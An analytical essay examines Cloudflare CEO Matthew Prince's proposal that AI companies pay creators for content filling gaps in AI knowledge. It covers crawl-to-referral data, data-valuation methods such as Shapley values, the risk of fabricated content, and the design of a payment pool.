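# Matthew Prince's proposal to pay creators for filling gaps in AI knowledge

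## What Prince proposed and the problem it was meant to solve

In July 2025 Matthew Prince, co-founder and chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, proposed that AI companies pay creators for work that fills gaps in their systems' knowledge, regardless of how many visitors it draws to a website. He compared AI systems to a block of Swiss cheese because they contain a great deal of knowledge but have holes in it.

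Prince is in a position to act on the idea. Cloudflare started in 2009 as a business-school project to move the firewall, the filter that protects a network from attack, into the cloud. Website owners route their traffic through its machines, which stop attacks, deliver pages faster, and can also detect and block an AI company's software. More than 20 percent of the web uses its network, according to an interview with Prince reported in *Cloudflare CEO expects bot traffic to hit 1,000 times human* (Rijo, 2026). About 80 percent of AI companies are also customers, Prince said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bernard L. Schwartz Annual Lecture With Matthew Prince of Cloudflare*.

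Prince often says that Cloudflare has "no dog in the fight", according to Digiday's profile of him, *The accidental guardian*. That is hard to accept as it stands, because Cloudflare sells services to both publishers and AI companies. When the analyst Ben Thompson asked him in Stratechery's *An Interview with Cloudflare Founder and CEO Matthew Prince* whether the company might become the middleman in a content market, Prince answered that if it added value it would capture some. He and his wife also own a local newspaper, the *Park Record* in Park City, Utah, which licenses stories to AI companies. These interests don't make him wrong, but most of the figures he cites in his case come from Cloudflare's own data.

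Prince says publishers came to him first. When Neil Vogel of the magazine group Dotdash Meredith complained about AI, Prince rolled his eyes and dismissed the complaint as the media's usual fear of new technology. Vogel and others told him to look at Cloudflare's own records, which changed his mind.

### The old bargain and how it broke

A crawler is a program that automatically fetches web pages. For most of the web's history, the most important crawlers belonged to search engines, above all Google. Prince's July 1 blog post for Cloudflare, *Content Independence Day* (2025), described the arrangement between Google and websites. Google copied a site's pages to build an index, then linked to them in its search results. When someone clicked a link, the site's owner could show that visitor advertisements, sell them a subscription, or simply enjoy having a reader. Google also supplied much of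 the advertising and audience measurement that sites used to earn money from visits.

An answer engine is a service, such as ChatGPT or the AI Overviews at the top of Google's results, that answers a question directly rather than only listing links. Its owner still needs other people's pages. In training, developers build the model from text they have already collected, and in retrieval, the system looks up pages when someone asks a question. Either way, the reader may have no reason to visit the source. Prince does not think this makes the product bad. *Cloudflare's 2025 Annual Founders' Letter*, which he wrote with his co-founder Michelle Zatlyn, calls a direct answer the better experience for 95 percent of users 95 percent of the time (Prince and Zatlyn, 2025).

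AI answers don't hurt all businesses equally. Someone who asks an AI which camera to buy must still buy it from a shop, so the shop keeps its sale, but the reviewer whose judgement informed the answer loses a reader. Subscriptions protect publishers only partly. Prince and Zatlyn point out that if a software agent can gather articles for many users, one person's newspaper subscription may end up serving all of them.

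Prince's main evidence is the crawl-to-referral ratio, the number of pages a company's crawlers fetch for each visitor it sends back to the site. He puts Google's ratio in about 2015 at two to one. His later figures vary by occasion. He gave early ones at the DLD conference in Munich and more that summer in a public conversation with the technology publisher Tim O’Reilly. He gave others at the Web Summit in Lisbon, which Edwards (2025) covered in *Cloudflare CEO says Google is abusing its monopoly in search*, and at the South by Southwest festival in Texas, in the Masters of Scale podcast episode *The internet is breaking. So what’s next?*

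| Date | Source | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DLD | 6 to 1 | no figure | no figure |
| First half of 2025 | Council on Foreign Relations | 6 to 1 | 250 to 1 | 6,000 to 1 |
| July 1, 2025 | Cloudflare | almost 10 times harder than the old Google | 750 times harder | 30,000 times harder |
| Summer 2025 | O’Reilly | 18 to 1 | 1,500 to 1 | 60,000 to 1 |
| November 2025 | Edwards | 20 to 1 | 1,500 to 1 | 40,000 to 1 |
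| March 2026 | Masters of Scale | 50 times harder than the old Google | 3,500 times harder | 65,000 times harder |

The figures vary partly because Prince used different units. In the July post he compared each company with the old Google, whose ratio was two pages per visitor, so a ratio of 1,500 made getting traffic 750 times harder, and Anthropic's 60,000 made it 30,000 times harder. Anthropic's 60,000 and 30,000 are therefore the same measurement, while the 40,000 from November is a later and lower one. The figures from March 2026 fit the series badly. Prince said then that getting traffic from Google had been 20 times harder eighteen months earlier, which would mean forty pages per visitor in the autumn of 2024, but in January 2025 he had put the ratio at six.

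The ratio also rises just as much when a company fetches more pages as when it sends fewer visitors. Anthropic's ratio rose tenfold within a few months of 2025, and a burst of crawling seems a more likely cause than a collapse in visits, which were already few. A high ratio shows that a site bears the cost of serving crawlers and gets little back, but not how many readers it has lost.

The inference is stronger for Google, because Prince told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that its crawling rate had not changed in ten years. If that stayed true, the move from six to one in January 2025 to twenty to one in November would mean Google's referrals fell by about 70 percent in under a year. Google told Edwards that its referral traffic was stable year on year. The ratios and Google's statement can both be right only if Google crawled a good deal more during 2025. Publisher data give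 some independent support for a decline over a longer period. Vogel told a conference panel that Google's share of his company's traffic had dropped from around 65 percent to the high 20s (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Cloudflare CEO warns of a ‘Black Mirror’ outcome*). The direction of the change is therefore fairly secure, but the exact multiples are uncertain.

### Traffic as a measure of value

Prince wants to change which content earns money, not only how it is paid for, because he thinks traffic was a poor measure of value even while the bargain held. He told Digiday that the surest way to get traffic is to appeal to people's worst instincts, "fear, greed, lust". In an earlier podcast, Masters of Scale's *Blocking AI crawlers to save the internet*, he described publishers like the Huffington Post and BuzzFeed testing headlines to find which produced the largest stress response in readers, because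 that headline would get the most clicks. He puts much of the blame on Google for teaching everyone to chase traffic, though he considers the company a net good for the world.

Prince and Zatlyn recall that people have pressed Cloudflare over the years to control what its customers publish, and that the company never thought an infrastructure provider should make editorial decisions. They came to see better incentives for creators, rather than more moderation, as the remedy. They also write that Cloudflare never built an ad blocker because ads were the only system of tiny payments that had worked at scale to support an open web.

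Prince gives examples here but no measurements, and the same traffic also paid for a good deal of serious reporting. Still, few people who have read the web's headlines over the past fifteen years will dispute the tendency. It matters more that someone can accept one of his two complaints without the other. They may agree that AI companies owe publishers money and still want payment by the page fetched or by the answer given, as in Cloudflare's own later systems, Pay Per Crawl and Pay Per Use. The case for paying for filled gaps also requires the premise that heavy use by machines is as unreliable a sign of worth as heavy clicking by people.

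### Three futures

Prince told Stratechery that he saw three possible outcomes, and that one of them would come about even if Cloudflare disappeared tomorrow.

In the bleakest scenario, answer engines take readers away from journalists, academics and researchers, who stop producing work because nothing replaces their lost income. Prince does not expect this, but he takes it seriously enough to argue with people who tell him online that drones have made reporters unnecessary.

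He finds it easier to imagine a few AI companies hiring journalists and researchers themselves. He compares this with Florence under the Medici, the banking family whose patronage kept artists in work. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, might set up his own version of the Associated Press or buy the research firm Gartner. There might be a conservative AI, a liberal one, a Chinese one and an Indian one, each with its own staff. Journalists would have an income, but readers would mostly pay for one system and learn only what its owner had commissioned. Prince regards that as a step back from a web that had spread knowledge widely.

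Prince wants AI companies to share part of their revenue with independent creators. He sketched a shared pool that each company would fund according to its number of users. He argues that the companies can be brought to pay because he expects chips and research talent to become cheap and plentiful and models to become more alike, leaving exclusive content to set services apart, much as it does for Netflix.

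That forecast is hard to reconcile with his own preference. If exclusive content wins customers, an AI company has a strong reason to employ the people who produce it, which is the Medici future. The list of three is also incomplete. Thompson, for example, makes his living from subscribers. He also pointed out to Prince that local newspapers had lost their reporters long before answer engines arrived. Prince replied that paying for traffic had never supported local news properly. That is plausible, but if so, restoring the old bargain would not rescue everyone the new one is supposed to help. At the panel that Lichtenberg covered, Janice Min of Ankler Media was also wary of the third future. She said Meta and Google had offered publishers deals too, and had later withdrawn them.

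### How the idea developed

In his earliest talks of 2025, including one at the Council on Foreign Relations, Prince said that the web's business model could not survive and that something had to change, but he did not propose a remedy. In the July post, he announced that Cloudflare would by default block AI crawlers that did not pay. He later specified that this applied to training and that the company had not blocked retrieval. Blocking came first because, as he often says, a market needs scarcity. A marketplace would follow, in which content would earn money according to how far it "furthers knowledge". Prince compared AI engines to cheese with holes, and content's contribution would be measured by the holes it filled. He admitted that he did not have all the answers and said that Cloudflare was working with economists and computer scientists.

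Prince elaborated on the proposal over the summer. In his first Masters of Scale interview, he distinguished new content that adds cheese where there is already cheese from content that fills a hole, and said that telling them apart was a technically solvable problem. As a precedent, he said that Spotify publishes a list of searches that return poor results, and that some musicians earn millions of dollars a year by writing songs to match them. He added in his conversation with O’Reilly that people who fill holes should receive recognition as well as money.

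Prince gave the most practical version of his proposal in the Stratechery interview in early September. He said that each AI company should rank content by its own method, with novelty as one of the criteria, and that Cloudflare should stay out of those judgements. As market evidence, he said that Reddit had received about seven times as much from AI companies as the *New York Times* for roughly the same amount of text. He said this was because nothing else can replace Reddit, whereas a model that has one big newspaper has most of what is in the others. On the Fortune panel that month, he again complained that newspapers are too similar, and he described AI as a fairly good mathematical model "of all human knowledge", with many holes.

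Prince and Zatlyn built on that phrase in their founders' letter of late September. They wrote that all the large language models added together form a map of what humanity knows and where the gaps are. An AI company could use the map to tell creators what it lacks; their example was the carrying capacity of unladen swallows. This is a bigger claim than the one in July, which concerned holes in an AI engine. A restaurant that opened last week in Park City is a gap in a chatbot's knowledge but not in human knowledge, since the people eating there know about it.

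Prince made the argument again in March 2026, in his second Masters of Scale interview. He said that AI companies know where the gaps in human knowledge are and want to fill them. He suggested that the companies hold an "Academy Awards of Content" for the work that advanced knowledge most in each field, and use a mathematical measure to pick the winners.

By that autumn, Prince was leading his case with the volume of machine traffic. According to Cloudflare, automated systems made 57.4 percent of requests for web content in June 2026, and "Bots don't click on ads," he told the Decoder podcast in September. Rijo reports that Prince again compared the remedy to Spotify, but this time to the pool of subscription money it distributes to rights holders according to usage. He expected local news and communities like Reddit to command the highest prices, so uniqueness still mattered. But a pool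 divided by usage would pay more for a popular story that the models could find in ten other places than for a rare fact that few people ask about.

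## What a knowledge gap is and how filling it could be scored

To divide a pool by usage, a company only has to count uses. To pay for filled gaps, someone has to know what an AI system lacked before a piece of content appeared, and how much of that lack the content removed. Prince has never set out his reasoning formally, but his interviews and the founders' letter contain an argument in four steps:

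1. Language models, taken together, approximate human knowledge.
2. The same models therefore show where knowledge is missing.
3. Content that fills a gap is worth more than content that repeats what the models already have.
4. AI companies can therefore pay creators according to the gaps they fill.

The third step is fairly safe. The second is the weakest, and the fourth depends on it.

### Whether language models map human knowledge

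Prince and Zatlyn call the sum of all language models a "pretty good" representation of human knowledge. Nobody has computed that sum, and it isn't obvious how to do it. If two models give different dates for a treaty, adding them does not settle the date. Developers also train on much of the same public web, so a tenth model adds less than the first did. The models approximate recorded text that a crawler or a licence could reach. Human knowledge also includes a plumber's feel for old pipes, a council clerk's memory and a company's private files, and little of that is in any model. "Pretty good" therefore seems a fair description of how models cover published knowledge in widely written languages, but a generous one for the rest of human knowledge.

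The second step has a deeper problem, which is that gaps in a language model are not visible the way holes in a cheese are. The model is a very large set of numbers that gives a probability to each possible next word, and it contains no list of facts with blanks in it. Someone who asks about a council vote that was missing from the training text may well get a fluent answer with a plausible but made-up result. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why this happens with isolated facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, they expect a model that has finished only its first stage of training to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern for the model to learn. They also argue that most benchmarks give more credit for a guess than for an admission of ignorance, so developers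 who train for high scores encourage guessing.

This objection comes from research on language models. Neither Ben Thompson of Stratechery nor Bob Safian, who hosts Masters of Scale, raised it when Prince told them about the holes. A good reply is that a company doesn't need to ask the model what it lacks. It can ask the model questions with known answers and count the failures. It can also ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree in meaning, a method that Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Answers that differ widely in meaning suggest that the model is making things up, though the method misses errors that the model makes consistently. Finally, the company can search its records for questions that users rephrased or gave up on.

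All of these checks start from a question. If nobody has recorded a vote or asked about it, there is no answer key, no scatter and no dissatisfied user. So AI companies can probably find gaps in what their systems know about topics people already ask about, but they cannot find an event that left no trace.

### What counts as a gap

Prince uses the same image for three different situations. In one, the knowledge exists in writing but a particular system doesn't have it. He told Masters of Scale in March 2026 that Google sees five pages for every one that Microsoft's Bing sees, and 3.5 for every one that OpenAI sees. He said the pages Bing misses include health, academic and local information. The missing pages have already been written, so OpenAI could fill its gap by getting access to them, and Google may not have the gap at all.

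In other cases, nobody has written the information down. Prince said in the same interview that he would love the *New York Times* to review individual hotel rooms, which someone would have to visit, so that a guest at the Marriott Marquis could choose between rooms 1427 and 1429. Council votes and laboratory results can also be gaps of this kind. This meaning of "gap" best fits the July post's talk of furthering knowledge.

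The founders' letter uses "gap" in a third sense, to mean a topic that users ask about and the system answers badly. Prince and Zatlyn's example is swallows, a reference to the film *Monty Python and the Holy Grail*, in which characters argue over whether a swallow could carry a coconut. An AI company would ask for more on the subject because subscribers "of a certain age and proclivity" keep looking it up, whether or not the answers would advance ornithology. Prince's Spotify comparison is a clearer example. On Masters of Scale in 2025, he made up an unanswered search for a disco song about how much fun it is to dance with your cat. Such a song would please some listeners without adding to human knowledge.

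In that interview Prince combined what people want to know with what advances knowledge, speaking of an "unmet human need to advance human knowledge". But the two can easily differ. A proof that thirty mathematicians can follow may advance knowledge a great deal while almost no subscriber asks for it, whereas many subscribers may ask about the menu at a celebrity's wedding, which adds little to knowledge. An AI company that depends on subscriptions has an obvious reason to favor what its subscribers ask about.

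The writer Paul Ford replied to the founders' letter in Ftrain's *Paywalls Victorious*. He found the prospect of writing to order for chatbots bleak, and he pointed out that a market of this kind already exists, in which AI companies pay people overseas very little to classify and create content. This is a serious objection to paying for gaps in what users ask about, because a company that can describe exactly what it wants written can give the description to the cheapest writer. The objection is weaker for unrecorded events, because a company can't describe what it wants written about an event it doesn't know has happened.

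A gap is also specific to a particular AI system. According to TBPN Digest's *Cloudflare's Matthew Prince launches default AI crawler blocking* (2025), a summary of an interview from the day of the July announcement, Prince said that a Taylor Swift interview would be worth a lot to a consumer chatbot and almost nothing to a medical AI, and that the reverse would be true of a new study of how acetaminophen interacts with chemotherapy. In the 2025 Masters of Scale interview, he imagined one AI company paying for a week's exclusive access to an interview with Swift about her new album. The company would mostly be paying to keep the interview out of its competitors' systems, which may be good business but would slow the spread of knowledge.

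### Novelty and reputation

Prince told Tech Brew (2025) that repetition is worth little because AI engines might read one or two stories about the day's events at the White House, but by the tenth there is no new information. If the *Park Record* is the only outlet to cover a new sushi restaurant in Park City, however, a chatbot without access to the paper can't recommend it to a skier from Tokyo. This argument is convincing as far as it goes, since more computing power can't produce the menu of a restaurant that nobody has described.

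He also told Tech Brew that models cut off from valuable content were reaching a plateau and that some had got worse. This is much weaker evidence, because he said it less than three months after Cloudflare's default blocking began, which left very little time for the blocking to affect a finished model. The leading models also kept improving through 2026.

In the Stratechery interview, Prince proposed scoring content on two axes, how reputable it is and how novel it is. He did not explain how to measure or combine them. Neither axis covers demand, which is the point of the swallow example. The table uses illustrative scores from 0 to 1 to show what difference leaving out demand could make.

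| Content | Novelty | Reputation | Demand | Novelty × reputation | All three multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth article on a national press briefing | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Only report of a town council vote | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.027 |
| Invented "exclusive" about a celebrity | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

On Prince's two axes, the council report scores six times as high as the fifth briefing article, which is what he wants. The invented exclusive also outscores the briefing article, which he presumably does not want. When demand is added to the score, the invented exclusive ranks first and the council report last. Even if the council report's author were entirely trustworthy, it would still rank below the invented exclusive, because few people ask about any one town. The invented exclusive's reputation score would have to fall to about 0.03 for the council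 report to overtake it.

Prince and Zatlyn suggest that AI companies already have much of the machinery for scoring. Developers prune their training data, and the letter describes the pruning algorithms as a roadmap to what is worth paying for. This is partly right, since developers routinely remove near-duplicates, which roughly amounts to refusing the tenth White House story. But they prune to improve the model on average, not to find new facts. *When Less Is More* (Marion, Üstün and colleagues, 2023) ranked training text by perplexity, a measure of how badly an existing model predicts it. The best results came from keeping text in the middle of the range and discarding both the most surprising and the most predictable. A payment scheme that used this filter would reject much of what looks newest. Pruning also only determines whether to keep a document, so it doesn't set the price a market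 would need.

### Measuring what a document adds

Researchers can measure a document's value to a model more directly with the leave-one-out method. They train the model with the document and again without it, and the difference in performance is the document's value. This is close to Prince's test of whether a new piece fills a gap in the model's knowledge or adds to what it already covers, but it fails when documents duplicate each other. If two newspapers report the same vote, removing either report changes nothing, so both get zero, even though removing both would lose the fact.

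The Shapley value avoids this. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, and Ghorbani and Zou (2019) applied it to training data in *Data Shapley*. For document *i* in a collection *N* of *n* documents, the value is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S) ]

The sum runs over every group *S* of documents that leaves out *i*, and *U(S)* is how well the system performs with only that group. The result is the average improvement from adding document *i*, taken over every possible order of adding the documents.

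Suppose five interchangeable articles report a briefing, and knowing what happened there is worth 1. The Shapley value gives each article 0.2, while leave-one-out gives each nothing. Paying in order of publication gives 1 to the first article and nothing to the rest, which seems closest to what Prince has in mind. The only report of a council vote gets its full value under all three rules, so the choice of rule matters most for stories that several outlets cover.

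Calculating exact Shapley values for a training set is infeasible. Ten documents form 1,024 possible groups, each further document doubles the number, and every group would need its own trained model. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), avoid retraining. They estimate how a model's output would change if one training example counted slightly more, using the direction in which that example pushes the model's internal numbers. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) estimates Shapley values during ordinary training, with negligible extra running time in its most efficient version, but the scores apply only to that run.

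Even scores that are easy to compute may reward the wrong people. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues traced the answers of a model with 8 billion parameters back through more than 160 billion tokens, or word pieces, of training text. Their method was the best at finding documents that had moved the model towards an answer, but an ordinary keyword search was better at finding documents that stated the fact. Some of the influential documents had only reinforced common names or familiar types of relationship. A fund that paid by influence would therefore pay for some pages that never mention the council vote. The mismatch shrank as models grew and trained on more text.

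Retrieval is easier to score, because a company can regenerate the answer without a given document and compare the two versions. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2025) did this with Shapley values in *Document Valuation in LLM Summaries*, using summaries of Amazon product reviews. They reduced the computation by grouping similar documents and computing a value for each group. This suits Prince's problem well, since ten reports of one briefing would fall into the same group and share its value.

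The mathematics does not determine what *U* should measure. The method pays creators for meeting demand if *U* is the share of users' questions that the system answers well, or for rare knowledge if *U* is the score on a test of obscure facts. If an event was previously unrecorded, nobody can write a test question about it until a report appears. That report may then be the only source for the correct answer, so an invented report would get a perfect score.

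Cloudflare's own work had not produced a novelty score by mid-2026. In *Making AI search smarter*, Conroy describes a research programme to give answer engines signals about which pages are fresh, which are of high quality and which have changed. He reports that more than half of the crawling by well-behaved bots refetches unchanged pages, so these signals could prevent a lot of waste. But they compare a page with its own earlier version, so a tenth story on the same White House news would still count as fresh. Cloudflare's Pay Per Use trial with the search company Ceramic comes a little closer to Prince's idea, because participating publishers get reports listing the top searches in which their content appeared. Spotify's list, as Prince described it, contains the searches that nothing satisfied, which is more useful for deciding what to write.

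### Fabrication and corroboration

An invented story can be as new to a model as a true one, and it costs much less to produce. This objection, too, comes from outside the interviews. When Prince described his two axes, Thompson asked only whether he wanted to make the market and leave the picking to others. Yet Prince is clearly aware of how cheap fabrication has become, because earlier in the same conversation he accused the answer engine Perplexity of collecting headlines and rough descriptions of articles it could not reach and making up the rest. A creator could fabricate material in the same way to earn novelty payments.

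Prince's reputation axis offers some protection, especially against anonymous sites set up to collect the money, but it works less well against a trusted source that lies. In 2017 *Der Spiegel* published Claas Relotius's article about Fergus Falls, a small town in Minnesota. Two residents, Michele Anderson and Jake Krohn, later published a long list of its fabrications. The article would have scored highly on both of Prince's axes, because no other outlet had anything like it and few magazines had a better reputation for fact-checking. The reputation axis also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage, since they start with no reputation.

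A fund could hold back part of the payment until someone else confirmed the story. But a strict novelty rule pays the second source nothing, so others would have less reason to check. The rule also undervalues confirmation. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each of two newspapers is four times as likely to publish it if it is true. The first report raises the probability from 50 to 80 percent. An independent second report raises it to 94 percent, while a mere rewrite of the first would leave it at 80. The independent report therefore adds 14 percentage points to the first one's 30, and under a Shapley calculation each newspaper would get credit for 22.

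A payment rule can account for corroboration if it scores how confident the system should be, and not just whether the system already has the fact. But an independent report can be hard to tell from a rewrite, since the two may read almost identically. In 2026, Prince told Masters of Scale that AI companies would pay a fortune for the notes behind a journalist's articles. He was thinking of the extra facts, but notes could also show that a second reporter had done her own reporting, as long as she could share them without exposing her sources, a problem he acknowledged.

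### Judging information before buying it

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a buyer cannot tell what information is worth without seeing it, and no longer needs to pay after seeing it. Continuations' *Crowdfunding Is More Likely to Replace Ads Than Micropayments* applies this problem to small payments for single articles. A reader won't pay before reading, because the article may be worthless to her, and once she has read it she is much less willing to pay.

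The paradox matters less for an AI company that licenses a publisher's whole catalogue, because good and bad articles average out. Paying for gaps means valuing each piece separately, and novelty is particularly hard to judge without reading the piece. A headline about a council vote doesn't show whether the article contains anything the AI system lacks. Thompson came close to this point when he told Prince that text can be copied without limit. Prince answered with his usual point about scarcity. Blocking keeps out a company that hasn't paid, but it doesn't help a willing buyer judge what the blocked article contains.

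Prince's proposal contains a better answer, although he offered it to keep Cloudflare out of editorial decisions. Each AI company would plug its ranking method into Cloudflare's system or a competitor's, which would have access to the content and rank it for the company. The company could then learn an article's score without receiving its text. *Redesigning Information Markets in the Era of Language Models* (Weiss, Rahaman and colleagues, 2024) explores a related idea. In its simulated market, software agents inspect information for a buyer and forget whatever they do not buy, which a human reader cannot do on request.

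Another option is to pay afterwards. Ceramic pays the publishers in its trial with Cloudflare when their content appears in its search results, so nobody has to predict what an article will be worth. But these payments depend on how often the content is used, so if only one resident asks how the council voted, the newspaper that sent a reporter to the meeting is paid once.

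## Who would pay, how much, and who would decide

Prince has been more specific about raising the money than about dividing it. In the Stratechery interview, he suggested that each AI company pay one dollar a year into a shared pool for content creators for every monthly active user, meaning anyone who uses its service at least once in a month. A startup with 50,000 users would owe $50,000, and a company with 500 million users would owe $500 million. He called this a straw man for others to improve, and said that distributing the money was "a whole other can of worms". In the founders' letter later that month, Prince and Zatlyn changed the charge to "some number of dollars" and said that the pool should go to whoever best filled the gaps in AI knowledge.

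### The size of the pool

Prince told Thompson that the pool would come to about $10 billion a year, enough to replace all the advertising revenue of the web outside closed platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. He did not think the sum outlandish because, he said, OpenAI alone spends more than that on chips.

Prince seems to have arrived at the $10 billion total before the dollar. In *Cloudflare at KeyBanc Forum* (2025), the transcript of an investor event a month earlier, he gives $10 billion as the yearly income of the ad-supported independent web. He also extrapolated from Reddit, which earned $140 million from its deals with Google and OpenAI. Cloudflare has 100,000 times as much content behind it, which would make all that content worth $14 trillion, or about half of US economic output. Prince dismissed that figure and asked whether $10 billion was achievable instead. The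 $10 billion is therefore what publishers would need to replace their ad income, not an estimate of what their work is worth to an AI company.

At one dollar each, $10 billion requires ten billion users, which is more than the number of people alive. The sum works only if people are counted once for each AI service they use. In Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear put the number of regular generative AI users at 2.5 billion in July 2026. Counting each of them once, a dollar a head raises $2.5 billion. To reach $10 billion, the charge would have to be four dollars, or the average user would have to use four services. Four dollars a year is less than 2 percent of the yearly cost of a $20 monthly subscription, so the mistake does not defeat the idea, although most users don't pay for a subscription.

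It is harder to decide who counts as a user. A company that sells its model to other businesses may have hardly any users of its own. If everyone who sees an AI Overview is a user, Google's bill could be larger than anyone else's. A per-user charge would also be the same for a programming assistant and a news chatbot with a million users each, though the programming assistant needs far less journalism. The founders' letter also mentions taking a portion of subscription fees and advertising revenue. A charge on revenue would avoid some of these problems, but it would collect little from a company that gives its service away to win customers.

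### Each AI company as judge

Prince leaves the ranking of content to each AI company because, as he told Thompson, Cloudflare is "not an editor". That is a good reason for Cloudflare not to rank content itself. It sits in front of a fifth of the web, so if it set one score for everyone, it would have enormous influence over what people write. Prince expects OpenAI's ranking to differ from Anthropic's and Perplexity's. With many AI companies ranking separately, a creator undervalued by one could still earn money from the others.

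Prince has not explained how the separate rankings would combine into payments. Suppose a general chatbot pays $800,000 into the pool and a medical AI pays $200,000, and three publications share the money. The table uses invented rankings to show two possible rules for dividing it.

| Publication | Chatbot's ranking | Medical AI's ranking | Each company's money follows its own ranking | Fund averages the two rankings |
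|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music magazine | 60% | 0% | $480,000 | $300,000 |
| Town newspaper | 30% | 5% | $250,000 | $175,000 |
| Medical journal | 10% | 95% | $270,000 | $525,000 |

If each company's money follows its own ranking, each company spends its budget as it likes, and the pool only determines how large that budget must be. If the fund averages the rankings instead, the medical AI's company supplies a fifth of the money but directs half of it. A small company could then join cheaply and rank its friends' work at the top.

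Either way, the companies that pay for the work also score it. With a fixed total, a company can't cut its bill by giving everyone low scores, but it can still move money from one creator to another. The *New York Times*, for example, has sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and under Prince's plan OpenAI would score the newspaper's articles. The newspaper would have little way to check the scores, because novelty depends on what a model already contains, and AI companies mostly keep that secret. Creators have a similar problem with Pay Per Use, in which AI companies report what they have used, according to Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026).

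Stephanie Cohen, Cloudflare's chief strategy officer, defended separate valuations when she spoke to Morrissey for *A Spotify model for AI*. An AI company knows what a piece of information is worth to its own business, she said, and the value may depend on whether it arrives at once or ten minutes later. She expected publishers to disagree with the valuations, as sellers do in most markets, where a buyer who rejects the price goes without. But a creator in a pool doesn't set a price and can only accept a share or withdraw the work.

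An audit would help, though Prince has not proposed one. The rankings would run on Cloudflare's system or a competitor's, so the operator could record scores and let an outsider submit test articles to check whether similar work gets similar grades. Publishing the algorithms in full would be simpler, but creators would then write for the algorithms, as they learned to do for Google's.

### The Spotify comparison

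Both Prince and Cohen point to music streaming as proof that a pool can work. Prince told the KeyBanc audience that the whole music industry had a market value of about $8 billion the day before Apple launched iTunes, its download shop. Spotify's monthly subscription, rather than the 99-cent song, became the lasting model, and he said that Spotify had paid $10 billion to the people who make music in the previous year.

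The comparison makes streaming look more successful than it was. Prince compared the value of companies' shares with a year of payments, and listeners were already spending well over $10 billion a year on recorded music when iTunes appeared. Spotify also pays record labels and other rights holders, who pass on to musicians whatever their contracts require. The comparison still shows that an industry whose product people were copying for free can come to earn a large, regular income from subscriptions.

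Small artists have benefited less from the arrangement. Spotify broadly divides its pool by each artist's share of all streams. Suppose two subscribers each pay $10. One plays a local band 100 times and the other plays a star 900 times. Ignoring Spotify's cut, the band gets $2 and the star $18, so most of the first subscriber's money goes to someone she never played. In 2021 SoundCloud, a rival service, introduced a rule for independent artists that sends each listener's money to the artists that listener plays. The band would get $10 under that rule. Since 2024 Spotify has also paid no recording royalties on tracks with fewer than 1,000 streams in the past year.

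A pool for filled gaps doesn't have to copy these rules, and Prince's complaint about traffic suggests that it shouldn't. But streams are easier to count than filled gaps. Cohen said Cloudflare started with Pay Per Crawl because "you can count a crawl". Despite her comparison to Spotify, she told Morrissey that auctions and one-to-one negotiations were equally possible, and that Cloudflare did not know which model would prevail.

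### Keeping unpaid crawlers out

Any pool depends on scarcity, meaning that AI companies can't copy the content without paying. If a company can copy an article for free, paying for it only raises the company's costs above its rivals'. Cohen said that no company wants to be "the sucker" who pays alone. According to Edwards, Prince reported that all the major AI companies agree in private that they ought to pay, but they can agree while waiting for someone else to start. Prince and Zatlyn expect the rest of the market to follow quickly once a few companies pay, whether by choice or because they are forced to.

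Blocking crawlers is supposed to end the waiting. Sites have traditionally used a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, but crawlers can ignore it. Cloudflare can refuse the connection or respond with the web's standard code 402, "payment required". About two months after the July 2025 launch, Cohen said that sites on Cloudflare's network were sending a billion of these responses a day. When Morrissey asked how many crawlers had agreed to pay, she replied that a market had to exist first. The figure therefore shows how often sites request payment, not whether anyone will pay. Her better evidence was that large publishers found AI companies more willing to negotiate after being blocked.

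Thompson doubted that blocking could hold, because text is so easy to copy. He compared the problem to spam, which still exists despite Prince's years of fighting it. Prince answered that he had once thought spam unbeatable too, and that the industry had largely solved it. The analogy is imperfect because a spam filter that misses one message in a hundred is still useful, while an AI company may need only one leaked copy of an article. It may not even need the copy, since copyright protects a reporter's wording but leaves other sites free to restate the facts. Blocking probably gives a news story a head start of minutes or hours. It gives longer protection to material that nobody rewrites, such as a large archive of forum discussions.

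Thompson next objected that 45 percent might join the scheme and the other 55 percent would "run the table". Prince conceded that this could happen but said that holdouts would struggle without access to the content. He gave the example of Reddit, which shut out even Google until Google paid. That is good evidence for Reddit, which has no substitute, but if the big newspapers are as interchangeable as Prince believes, one of them gains little by blocking while the others stay open. Newspapers would have to block together, and agreeing to do so could raise problems under competition law.

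Prince also expects large publishers and large AI companies to make most of the deals directly. When Thompson said this was bad for small creators, Prince replied that Cloudflare could negotiate for them and for small AI companies. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023, most negotiated individually, and doubt that licensing will fully replace the income publishers have lost. Prince has not said whether a company could deduct what it pays in direct deals from what it owes the pool. If it could, there might be little left for small creators to share.

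### Google's combined crawler

Google is the largest obstacle to scarcity because its crawler, Googlebot, gathers pages for both search and AI answers. Cloudflare argues that publishers can't realistically block it and so must accept AI Overviews as well. Weiss and colleagues report that Google supplies about 88 percent of referral traffic and can reach roughly twice as much content as the leading AI companies. On the panel that Lichtenberg covered, Neil Vogel called Google a "bad actor" for using one crawler for both purposes. He called OpenAI a good one; it separates its crawlers and has a deal with his company. Prince told Edwards that it is hard to ask OpenAI or Anthropic to pay for something that Google gets free.

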